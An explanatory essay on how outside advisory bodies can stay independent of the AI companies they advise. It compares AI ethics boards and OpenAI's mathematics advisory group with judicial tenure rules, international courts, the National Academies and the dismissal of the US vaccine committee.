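# How to keep outside advisors independent of the AI companies they advise

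## What makes an outside advisor independent

AI companies often ask outsiders, such as academics, doctors, lawyers or former officials, to advise on their decisions or check them. The groups these outsiders form may be called councils, panels, ethics boards or trusts. Most are advisory, meaning they can recommend a course of action but cannot compel the company to take it.

An advisor is independent to the extent that the company cannot reward, punish or replace them because of their advice. A rule that stops the company from doing so is an insulation mechanism. This matters most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' published safety policies, found that most had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions.

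### Why companies ask, and why the arrangement is fragile

Some companies seek outside advice because they need to know something. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September 2026) that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. The pace had surprised its own mathematicians, and staff were debating how best to inform the field. Other companies want access to government, and Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, recruited former senators and senior defence and intelligence officials to a council that would find national security uses for AI and deepen the company's partnerships with it. Such a council can do its job without being independent.

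Wanting credibility is a more awkward reason to appoint outside advisors than wanting expertise. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expect a company with an external board to look more responsible because the commitment is harder to fake. They also warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles mainly for public relations. A company that wants expertise loses little when an advisor disagrees, but one that wants credibility needs advisors who are visibly free to criticize it, and must tolerate their criticism.

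A company usually has the means to limit its outside advisors' independence, because the management that receives the advice also tends to write the advisory body's charter, choose its first members, set their fees and decide whether the body continues. Google closed ATEAC, its external council on AI, a week after announcing it in 2019. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them.

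### Advisors, auditors, directors and regulators

Schuett and colleagues observe that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to act, but they list other sources of pressure: members can publish their view or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can protest. The one exception they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its decisions bind Meta only by contract, so the worst legal consequence of defying them is liability for breach.

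Auditors and evaluators examine a company's practices or its models and report what they find. They can insist on seeing whatever a contract or law entitles them to see, and they can refuse to give a clean report, but they cannot halt anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit on today's evaluators. Auditing has a developed set of independence rules to borrow from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, limits on selling the company other services, and disclosure of financial ties. It also notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, which is just as much a problem for anyone recruiting advisors.

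Directors set a company's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its senior executives, though many work part-time and depend on management for information. A trustee's powers come from the document that creates the trust, and may be extensive or very limited.

The law gives a regulator power to write rules, investigate and impose penalties within its own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a bank supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. But a regulator may not use the powers it has. The Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

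Job titles are a poor guide to which role someone holds. If a company renames its evaluator a "supervisor" and changes nothing else, the evaluator still cannot stop a model's release.

### Six questions

A company can control its advisors in only a few ways, and six questions cover most of them. A recent case helps illustrate them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a group of nine mathematicians who call themselves the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group.

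Advisors' independence depends partly on who picks them, because a company that selects people who already agree with it never needs to pressure them. OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about a board of its own, but they declined and organised independently, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," said Melanie Matchett Wood, a member of the group. OpenAI still had a slight influence on the membership, since the mathematicians it had approached invited the others. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board should also choose its own new members, because a company that fills each vacancy can change the board's direction over time.

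A company that pays its advisors can put pressure on them by threatening to withhold the money. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year and a further $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta gives money several years in advance to a trust that funds its Oversight Board, so that no single decision puts the next year's budget at risk. The mathematicians take no payment, which avoids the problem most cleanly but limits what a body can do. People with other jobs can review a set of guidelines for free, but very few could spend half of every week inside a company without pay.

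An advisor's independence depends partly on who can remove them and on what grounds. Under at-will removal, the company can dismiss a member at any time without giving a reason. For-cause removal limits dismissal to listed grounds such as misconduct or incapacity. Schuett and colleagues would require both a special majority and a special reason, and would rule out removal over the substance of a member's decisions. A member whose term is about to expire and who wants another also has a motive to please whoever grants it. A fixed, non-renewable term removes that motive. None of this protects members if the company can dissolve the whole body.

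*What may the advisors see?* Advisors cannot object to a plan they have not heard about. Even when a company discloses a plan, it can delay information, overemphasize the reassuring parts or put the important page deep in a long document, and it may do some of this unintentionally. There is a trade-off with the earlier questions. Employees on an internal board learn a good deal from working at the company, but management can disband their board at will. An external board is harder to punish but has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share.

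An advisor's independence depends partly on whether they may speak publicly. A confidentiality agreement can silence a well-informed critic. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, reported that members had signed nothing to restrict what they say in public "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". The broader that exception is, the less the freedom is worth, because the most serious objections often rest on confidential facts. A public dissent right, meaning a written entitlement to publish disagreement without the company's permission, would settle beforehand whether members may object publicly. Without one, a member who wants to object openly may have to resign first, and so lose access to the facts.

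The last question is *whether the company must answer*. A company loses almost nothing by staying silent, and advice that gets no reply is soon forgotten. A duty to respond obliges the company to answer publicly, with reasons, by a deadline. The company still makes the decision, but it is harder for it to pretend that nobody raised the issue. Hairer acknowledged that the mathematicians had no such protection, saying that AI labs "can choose to simply ignore" what the group tells them.

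### An earlier framework

In an early systematic treatment of the subject, Schuett and colleagues listed five choices that a company faces when it designs an ethics board and asked how each affects the board's ability to reduce risks from AI. Independence is only one of several factors they considered, so their list partly overlaps with the six questions.

| Design choice | What it covers | Which of the six questions it bears on |
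|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advising directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting ethics principles, hearing whistleblowers | None directly |
| Legal structure | A separate legal entity or a part of the company; committees | Who can remove; what advisors see |
| Membership | Appointment, departure, size, expertise, time commitment, pay | Who picks; who pays; who can remove |
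| Decision-making | Voting, quorum, meetings, records, whether decisions bind | Speaking publicly and the company's answer, both in part |
| Resources | Funding, information, outside expertise | Who pays; what advisors see |

The first row shows a weakness in the six questions. A body can do well on all six and still have a remit so narrow that nothing important reaches it. Procedure also deserves more attention than it gets. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board may be unable to respond to an emergency.

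The framework has gaps on the last two questions. On publicity, it covers minutes, annual reports and resignation in protest, but doesn't entitle individual members to publish a disagreement while they stay in post. On the company's side, it treats decisions as either binding or not. It says the contract should specify when the directors can override binding decisions, and it relies on outcry and resignations when decisions aren't binding. It leaves out the middle option of requiring the company to reply. That omission matters because Schuett and colleagues themselves expect many companies to refuse a board with binding powers.

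### Rules and behaviour

Each of the six questions can be answered from the charter, which shows independence on paper, or from what happens when advice is unwelcome, which shows independence in practice. Political scientists have measured how much the two differ for government regulators, which have far more written protection than any company's advisors.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, scored agencies' formal independence by features such as the length and renewability of terms, dismissal procedure and source of budget. They compared those scores with a measure of independence in practice, based on evidence such as partisan appointments, movement of staff between politics and the agency, and outside influence on its budget. Across 16 European regulators, formal independence explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians.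 Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than their statutes suggested, whereas the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong formal protections but little actual independence. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

The individual mismatches support that conclusion better than the statistics do. With 16 cases, the estimated effect of formal rules was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied agencies in seven sectors and seventeen Western European countries in 2012 and found that formal independence was an important determinant of actual independence after all. They measured actual independence indirectly, by how long agency heads lasted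 in office and how often one left within six months of a change of government. A head who obliged every government in turn would also last a long time, so a compliant head can be counted as independent. Still, theirs is the wider of the two studies, and it gives good reason to think that written rules contribute to actual independence.

Hanretty and Koop found that the strength of the rule of law and the number of "veto players" also mattered. Veto players are the actors who must all agree before anyone can punish or reward the agency. A company's advisors tend to be poorly protected in both respects, because their charter is not a statute and often a single management team can amend it. This suggests checking who else would have to consent before the company could remove a protection, as well as how the protection is worded.

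Advisors can be independent even without formal protections. AGMAI's public description of itself contains no terms of office or removal procedure, but its members are hard to punish because they hold posts at universities and research institutes, take no money from OpenAI and offer the same advice to any AI company that asks.

### Free and ignored

Hanretty and Koop measure an agency's independence separately from the scope of its powers, and an advisor's independence should likewise be judged separately from its influence. Independence depends on what the company can do to the advisor, however much the advisor can get the company to do. An internal board on good terms with management may have plenty of influence but hardly any independence. The mathematicians were soon closer to the opposite position, with independence but little influence.

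AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* was published on 29 September 2026, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey. It opened with a request that AI labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers cannot use. The rest covered how to release existing results. It recommended that labs deposit them in repositories no lab controls, publish the prompts, time and cost behind each one, and disclose how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve.

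A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice, and it had followed some of it. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, an average figure for computing effort and statistics on the problems attempted, and it promised to fund workshops. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for community-hosted alternatives. It did not mention the request to stop, and wrote that it was important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

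The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's position. A milder reading is possible, because AGMAI wrote most of its recommendations assuming that labs would carry on regardless. OpenAI adopted much of AGMAI's advice about presentation but kept the practice AGMAI had asked it to give up, and no rule required it to explain why.

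Hairer had predicted before the release that labs would try to spin whatever the group said. The argument for joining anyway was that mathematicians could hardly complain about a lab's behaviour if they had refused to answer when it asked how to do better.

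## Courts: secure tenure, protected pay and published dissent

The mathematicians of AGMAI are hard to punish because universities and research institutes pay them. Judges rarely have a second employer, so they need written rules to protect them. These rules vary between countries and between American states, which has let researchers compare how judges behave under strong and weak protections.

### Tenure and pay in the US federal courts

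Article III of the US Constitution, which governs the federal courts, gives judges their posts "during good behaviour", which in practice means for life unless they resign, retire or commit serious misconduct. The president nominates judges and the Senate confirms them. To remove a judge, the House of Representatives must impeach, or formally accuse, the judge and the Senate must convict. This is a demanding version of for-cause removal. Congress sets judges' pay and may raise it, but cannot cut the pay of a judge already in office.

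Alexander Hamilton gave the classic defence of these rules in *The Federalist 78* (1788), one of a series of essays urging Americans to adopt the Constitution. He argued that courts are weak because the executive commands force and the legislature controls money, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and rely on the executive to carry out their rulings. He thought the other branches could therefore overpower or intimidate the courts, and that nothing would do more to keep judges firm than permanent tenure.

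Hamilton rejected renewable terms by considering each group that might grant the renewal. If the president or Congress did it alone, judges would try to please that branch. If both had to agree, judges would avoid offending either, and if voters decided, judges would chase popularity. He concluded that periodic appointments would be fatal to independence "however regulated, or by whomsoever made". That conclusion is broader than his argument supports, because he assumes the judge wants another term and never considers terms that can't be renewed.

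His other reason for permanence applies to any temporary post. Few people have both the legal knowledge and the integrity to judge well, and they would be reluctant to give up a good living in private practice for a job that soon ended. AI companies have a similar problem recruiting advisors, since the people who understand frontier models best can often earn far more by building them.

Hamilton also expected independent judges to affect laws that never reached them, because a legislature that foresees resistance from the courts will soften an unjust law before passing it. Advisors could have the same effect on a company if its managers expected them to object publicly. Counting only the decisions that advisors reversed would therefore understate their influence.

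Hamilton's *The Federalist 79* (1788) defends protecting judges' pay on the principle that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Some state constitutions had already promised judges "permanent" salaries, but in some cases legislatures had evaded the requirement. The federal clause is more exact and forbids any reduction while the judge remains in office. It allows increases because a sum that was generous in 1788 might be inadequate fifty years later. The president's pay cannot change during a term, since a salary that is adequate at the start will rarely become inadequate within four years.

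Even under the rule's exact wording, Congress can offer judges a pay rise as a reward, or let inflation shrink their salaries by doing nothing. A company that copied the rule could influence its advisors in the same two ways unless it also tied their fees to inflation and paid them all on the same scale.

Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one non-renewable term of twelve years, the option that Hamilton passed over. The term is long enough to make leaving another career worthwhile. Its weakness is that a judge may leave the court with years of working life ahead, and so has some reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

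### Judges who must win re-election

Trial judges in 39 American states have much less security than federal judges because they must stand for re-election. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, asked whether this affects how judges sentence. They reasoned that voters know little about most of a judge's work, so a single publicised case can decide their opinion of the judge. Voters are also more likely to notice a sentence that seems too light than one that seems too harsh. A judge who wants to stay in office therefore has a motive to err towards harsher sentences, and that motive strengthens as the election approaches.

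Huber and Gordon tested this prediction on 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges did become more punitive as re-election came nearer. They attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to the effect, an average of roughly 30 to 45 days per case. On their theory, most of the extra time would have fallen on defendants whose cases came up late in a judge's term.

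*Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found a similar pattern in felony sentences by 265 judges in Washington State. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. State guidelines set a range for each sentence, but judges have some discretion to exceed it. Departures above the range rose by 50% over the cycle and accounted for much of the increase in sentence length. Political pressure thus affected sentences largely where judges had discretion, which is a bad sign for advisors because their work consists almost entirely of discretionary judgment.

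Both studies compare sentences that judges passed at different points in their election cycles. This is a stronger design than comparing elected judges with appointed ones, who may differ in background and work under different laws. Berdejó and Yuchtman also ran falsification tests, checking for the effect where electoral pressure should not produce it, to rule out other explanations.

These judges do risk losing re-election. *Electoral Connection in Court* (2023) looked at changes in what local voters wanted and found that judges whose districts had become more conservative did not change their sentencing, and that they won re-election less often.

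This research can't show whether the harsher sentences were wrong, since a judge who moves towards the voters before an election may be moving towards the right sentence. The studies also measure only pressure that rises and falls with the election cycle, so their estimates could be too low if fear of losing office makes judges severe throughout their terms. They don't show how the same judges would have sentenced with life tenure. The best-known findings come from a few states, mainly Pennsylvania, Washington, Kansas and North Carolina, and they concern criminal sentencing, which attracts more public anger than most legal work.

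The results are also hard to apply to companies because a company knows its advisor's work far better than voters know a judge's. Voters may remember one case in a thousand, but a company deciding whether to renew an advisor's contract has read every memo the advisor wrote. Advisors therefore probably have more to fear from the company than judges do from voters, though nobody has measured this with comparable data.

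### Which written protections work

Sentencing studies show that insecurity changes judges' decisions, but constitutional guarantees of security may not be honored. Research on regulators by Gilardi and Maggetti and by Hanretty and Koop reached conflicting conclusions about whether formal protections matter. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) addresses the same question for courts by comparing the protections in national constitutions with judges' independence in practice.

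They argued that protections work in combination, and that earlier studies had disagreed partly because those studies treated each one separately. Their results supported this. Rules on selecting and removing judges were the only written protections that increased independence in practice, and they did so when a constitution had both. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in places where other institutions could check the executive.

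Judicial independence requires limits on both appointment and dismissal. A government that cannot dismiss judges, but picks them without anyone else's consent, will pick loyal ones. If it has to share the choice but can dismiss judges freely, it can wait for a ruling it dislikes and then dismiss the judges responsible. Similarly, a company that announces it will remove advisors only for cause, but keeps sole control over who joins, can still pick loyal ones.

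The finding fits poorly with Hamilton's view that permanent tenure and protected pay matter most. But life tenure protects judges only if the rules make them hard to remove, so part of the benefit he saw in tenure may appear in the figures as an effect of removal rules. He had also seen legislatures evade vague promises about pay, and a statistical comparison that counts weak clauses alongside strong ones would tend to understate the effect of the strong ones. Countries whose politicians already respect judges may also be more willing to write strict rules, in which case some of the independence that follows would have existed anyway.

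### The judicial trilemma

American judges who are outvoted can publish a signed dissent and stay in office. A federal judge can do this safely because nobody will later decide whether to reappoint them. When a judge serves a renewable term, a signed dissent shows the people who control the renewal how that judge voted.

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, who study international courts, called this conflict the "judicial trilemma" in 2017. They argued that a court can fully achieve at most two of three things: independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability in international courts mostly means that governments decide whether a judge serves again. Transparency here means that outsiders can identify how individual judges voted.

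A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows what the vote was and controls something the judge wants, so a judge is reasonably safe if the government lacks either. Independence is at risk when the government has both, although Dunoff and Pollack do not suggest that every judge in that position gives in.

| Court | Term of office | Individual votes | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
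| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, non-renewable | Public | Accountability through reappointment |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Some independence |
| World Trade Organization Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

The EU Court of Justice issues a single judgment with no dissents and does not reveal how many judges supported it. This secrecy compensates for the judges' renewable terms, a weakness the court's founders knew about. During the negotiations that created the court in the early 1950s, a Belgian delegate protested that six-year renewable terms would leave judges dependent on the goodwill of ministers, and asked for nine years instead, but the French proposal of six years prevailed. The negotiators also rejected published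 dissents, an idea raised by the Dutch delegation. Partly to compensate, the French then suggested adding an advocate-general, who publishes a non-binding opinion on a case before the judges decide it. As a result, readers can often compare the judgment with a reasoned alternative. In 1995 the court told governments that it would not object to longer, non-renewable terms, but its judges still serve six years and can seek renewal.

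The European Court of Human Rights made the opposite choice, but only after decades in which its judges signed their opinions and served renewable terms. In 1997 its Bulgarian judge, Gotchev, joined a unanimous ruling that Bulgaria had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The following year the Bulgarian government declined to renominate him. This gave other judges reason to worry about voting against their own governments, although the timing does not prove that the ruling was the motive. A treaty amendment agreed in 2004 and in force since 2010 replaced the renewable six-year term with a single nine-year term, and the judges kept their right to publish separate opinions.

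Dunoff and Pollack interviewed seven serving judges of that court, and all seven supported the change. Several added that some pressure remained. Many judges there are fairly young and will want a judicial, government or university post at home when they leave. A non-renewable term means they cannot be rewarded with reappointment, but the prospect of a later job may still influence them.

Judges on the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, cast public votes and serve renewable terms, so states can retaliate for a ruling at the next election. In 1966 the court's Australian president, Percy Spender, cast the tie-breaking vote in a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa. After a strong political backlash, Spender declined to stand for re-election. Other states were angry enough to reject Kenneth Bailey, the lawyer Australia nominated instead,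 even though he had taken no part in the ruling.

Secrecy doesn't always protect judges either. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body gave any separate opinions anonymously, but in 2011 the United States refused to support a second term for its own member, Jennifer Hillman. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member, citing objections to rulings that member had taken part in. Anonymity can't protect a judge from a government that is willing to punish individuals for a collective decision. The United States later blocked new appointments too, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals.

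The legal scholar Gleider Hernández objects that the trilemma is too American in outlook and too selective, and he would add a fourth value, the collective authority of the court itself (reported in De Búrca, 2017, *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*). Some EU judges similarly defended unanimous judgments as a source of legitimacy. The interview evidence is also modest. Dunoff and Pollack spoke to 19 current and former judges at four courts and did not claim that the sample was representative, and the judges had a personal interest in job security. But the basic mechanism does not depend on the interviews, and the Bulgarian and American episodes fit it well.

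Secrecy protects EU judges because governments are not in the room when they deliberate. Company advisors usually discuss their views with the managers who will decide whether to keep them, so the company learns who objected even if the public doesn't. Hiding the advisors' votes from the public would therefore reduce transparency without making them much more independent. Advisors who speak frankly to management need non-renewable terms, whether or not the advisory body publishes dissents.

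### Objections to life tenure

Life tenure protects judges from pressure once appointed, but it also makes each appointment more valuable. A president who can fill a seat for thirty years has a strong reason to choose an ally. In *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, Cohen and Yang studied the sentences of more than 500,000 federal defendants. Courts assigned the cases to judges at random, so differences between the judges' sentences were unlikely to reflect differences between the defendants. Compared with Democratic appointees, Republican appointees gave black defendants 3.0 months more relative to similar non-black defendants, and gave women 2.0 months less relative to similar men. These differences were larger when judges had more discretion.

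All these judges had the tenure and pay protection that Hamilton wanted. Their defenders can fairly reply that shorter terms would not have made them less partisan, since an ally appointed for twelve years is as partisan as one appointed for thirty. The better remedy is to change who has a say in appointments, which Melton and Ginsburg's result also supports. Still, a fixed term makes each appointment matter less. If the terms also expire in different years, as they could on an AI company's panel, no single set of managers fills every seat at once.

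Entrenchment is a related worry. The Center for Effective Government, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes accountability as the idea that public officials should answer to someone for their decisions, and a judge with life tenure answers to very few people. Hamilton thought this was largely the purpose of life tenure. He wanted judges to resist "ill humours", temporary moods in which a majority might oppress a minority, until the public either calmed down or formally changed the Constitution. His argument is strongest when judges apply a text that others wrote and the public can amend. Advisors on AI often have no such text, so life tenure would entrench their personal opinions, with no equivalent of a constitutional amendment to correct them.

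Permanent tenure may also give a government more reason to attack judges. Guim (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics*, observes that a government gains little by attacking a judge it can soon replace. Removing a judge who would otherwise stay for life may be worth the political damage. Guim discusses Ecuador, where Congress dismissed 27 Supreme Court judges in 2004. The argument suggests that a moderately long term could be safer than a permanent one, at least where the rules against removal are weak. Most company charters are weaker than most constitutions, and a management that cannot wait for a troublesome advisor's term to end may close the panel.

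In 1788 New York required its senior judges to retire at sixty, and critics of the proposed federal Constitution complained that it had no way to remove a judge who was no longer capable. Hamilton answered that nobody knew how to measure mental ability, so a power to dismiss judges for incapacity would mostly serve personal and party grudges. He also thought that most people who lived past sixty kept their judgment, and that a large share of the bench was unlikely to decline at the same time. He considered it cruel to dismiss people too old to find other work in a country that did not pay pensions.

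The last argument no longer applies, since retired federal judges now receive pensions. The warning about abuse still holds, and it applies to advisors too. A company that can remove members for "incapacity" and decides for itself what the word means can remove them almost at will. An age limit or fixed term avoids that because it requires no judgment about the individual.

An advisor's expertise can go out of date long before their mind declines. A judge's knowledge of precedent, which Hamilton said took long study to acquire, can stay useful for decades, but AI changes so quickly that an advisor who stopped following the research could be badly out of date within a year or two. This is a reason to prefer terms much shorter than a German judge's. The drawback is that more members would leave and need another job, quite possibly in the AI industry.

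### Cases that must be heard, orders that must be obeyed

A judge's protections are useful because courts have two powers that advisors normally lack. The first is compulsory jurisdiction, which allows a court to hear a case whether or not the defendant agrees. A government cannot keep a dispute out of court by not mentioning it, but a company can keep a decision from its advisors that way unless its rules specify what it must bring to them.

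Courts can also issue binding orders. Hamilton admitted that judges depend on the executive to enforce them, so courts too rely to some extent on the stronger party. But an official who disobeys a court visibly breaks the law, while a company that disregards advice usually breaks no law and may not even have to acknowledge that it received any.

International courts fall between domestic courts and outside advisors. The International Court of Justice's rulings bind the states involved, but it generally needs their consent before it can hear a dispute. States can therefore avoid the court by not submitting a case, much as a company can avoid its advisors by not asking them, and giving the judges more secure tenure or better pay would not change that.

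## Scientific academies and government advisory committees

The experts who write a report for the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine serve on a committee that disbands when the report is done, so unlike judges, they have no tenure to protect. The Academies focus on preventing a report's funder from influencing what it says. Governments also run standing committees, whose members advise the same officials year after year. These members can be vulnerable to dismissal. In June 2025, the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the country's vaccine committee at once.

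### How the National Academies handle a sponsored study

The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the US government under an 1863 charter. Existing members elect new ones, so no president or agency can fill the Academies with supporters. This protects the institution more than any particular study, because the experts on a study committee need not be academy members.

Federal agencies and other sponsors pay for the studies and have the most influence at the start, when they agree on the questions with Academies staff and board members. Together they write these questions into a statement of task. According to the National Academy of Engineering, a committee of the governing board must approve the statement, work plan and budget. The board often changes the task and occasionally turns down a study because the question is badly framed. A sponsor can still keep an awkward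 subject out of a report by not asking about it.

The National Academies, not the sponsor, choose the committee. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect. Interests held by a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child count too, but holdings under $15,000 and diversified mutual funds do not. A current job, directorship or paid consultancy with an affected organisation is also a conflict, however small the fee. The Academies can make an exception only if they cannot find anyone else with the right expertise who is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the report.

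By this standard, a paid member of an AI company's advisory board could not normally join a study that might affect the company's finances.

Past ties do not disqualify anyone, but members must disclose those from the last five years, as well as public statements in which they took a position on a central issue. The sponsor's employees may serve only if they bring unique expertise, have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject, and would not even appear to compromise the committee's independence.

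Committees gather evidence in public. They deliberate in private, which the National Academies say is meant to avoid "political, special interest, and sponsor influence". Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee does not know who they are. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* prohibits releasing the report to the sponsor or the public until this review is complete. The sponsor gets no opportunity to ask for changes.

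The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, governs groups that advise the federal government. In 1997 Congress added separate requirements for the National Academies. One of them bars an agency from using the advice of an Academies committee that the agency managed or controlled, even if it paid for the report.

The remaining pressure is commercial. A sponsor that dislikes a report cannot alter it, but can take its next study elsewhere.

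### Undisclosed conflicts

Most criticism of the Academies has been about who sits on their committees. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, examined the committees' membership and reported serious breaches of the 1997 requirements to avoid conflicts and balance points of view. It counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years as a direct conflict. The Academies' current policy treats a tie that has ended as something to disclose, so part of the disagreement is about whether past ties count as conflicts.

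Other cases are harder to defend. POGO (2021), a group that investigates government misconduct, drew attention to a 2011 report that argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. Nine of the 19 panel members had ties to opioid makers within three years of working on the study. On a later committee of 14, POGO counted seven members with undisclosed ties, besides two whose conflicts the Academies had disclosed. Readers need to know about such ties to judge the risk of bias, even though the ties don't prove that a member's conclusions were wrong.

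The Academies changed their conflict-of-interest policy only under pressure. They had last updated it in 2003, and when an outside analysis criticised the panel behind a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, they defended the policy as "tested and trusted". About a month later they agreed to review it, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. According to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, their president announced in May 2017 that they would print conflicts in the reports instead of only online, and would hold staff to the same policy as committee members.

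POGO published its count four years after that reform. Publishing disclosures achieves little if members omit information and nobody checks. The conflict policy also covers only individuals, while some of the money goes to the institution. POGO noted that the Academies had received millions of dollars from drug companies and had not given the full picture in a report on alleged overcharging by drug makers.

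### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The health secretary appoints its members to overlapping terms of up to four years. Like most federal advisors, they can be dismissed without cause.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist who became health secretary in 2025, dismissed all 17 members of the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on 9 June of that year. He said that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee. He also pointed out that the administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to appoint a majority. Overlapping terms cannot delay a new majority when the person who appoints members can also dismiss them early.

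Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, including several critics of vaccines or of pandemic policy, and added more members afterwards. In December 2025 the new committee voted to drop the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the government. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended Kennedy's appointments and blocked changes to the childhood vaccine schedule (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The order kept the replacements off the committee but did not reinstate the original 17.

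The government appealed, and an appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October. The government's lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because the courts might also block any new appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By that account, the country had gone more than six months without a working vaccine committee. The order may not survive, since Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one of the appeals judges could not tell what authority it was based on.

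### What the "fairly balanced" rule protects

FACA requires a federal advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's functions. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing official or special interests, and generally requires open meetings and public records. The groups suing over ACIP argued that Kennedy's appointees did not meet the balance requirement.

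The rule protects the public from one-sided advice but gives no member a right to stay. Kennedy could have complied fully while replacing all 17 members with an equally balanced group of 17. A court that enforces the rule can keep unsuitable people off a committee, but it cannot restore the experience lost when members are removed.

Enforcement is also uncertain. FACA does not specify which points of view count or how many of each make a fair balance, and some courts have concluded that they have no workable standard for judging it. FACA does not create a right to sue, so challengers usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions.

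The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers only groups that advise the federal government. When an AI company sets up a panel to advise itself, no law requires the panel to be balanced or to meet in public.

### Why the US government cannot simply promise tenure

Congress could try to protect government experts by allowing their dismissal only for cause, but the Constitution limits its power to do so. It gives executive power to the president, and the Supreme Court has increasingly read this to mean that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise it.

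*Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025) concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, 16 volunteer experts who grade medical screening and other preventive care. Most private insurers must cover, at no charge to the patient, anything the task force grades A or B. A Texas company objected to this requirement and argued that the members had so much power that the president should have nominated them and the Senate confirmed them, neither of which had happened.

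The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. It held that the health secretary could lawfully appoint the members because they were subordinate officials under the secretary's supervision. The secretary can dismiss them at will and can review and block their recommendations. The law that established the task force says its members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The majority did not think this wording prevented the secretary from dismissing them.

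The task force kept its influence over insurers only because its members were easy to remove. Stronger job protection would have put that influence at risk.

Senate confirmation is no longer a way to protect advisors from dismissal by the president. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, are confirmed by the Senate, and by statute the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the dismissal was lawful. It overturned a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such officials, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

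Both cases concern officials with legal power. Experts who only make recommendations are generally not "officers" under the Constitution, so Congress may still be able to protect them, though it rarely has. ACIP is harder to classify because some of its votes determine which vaccines a federal programme gives children for free.

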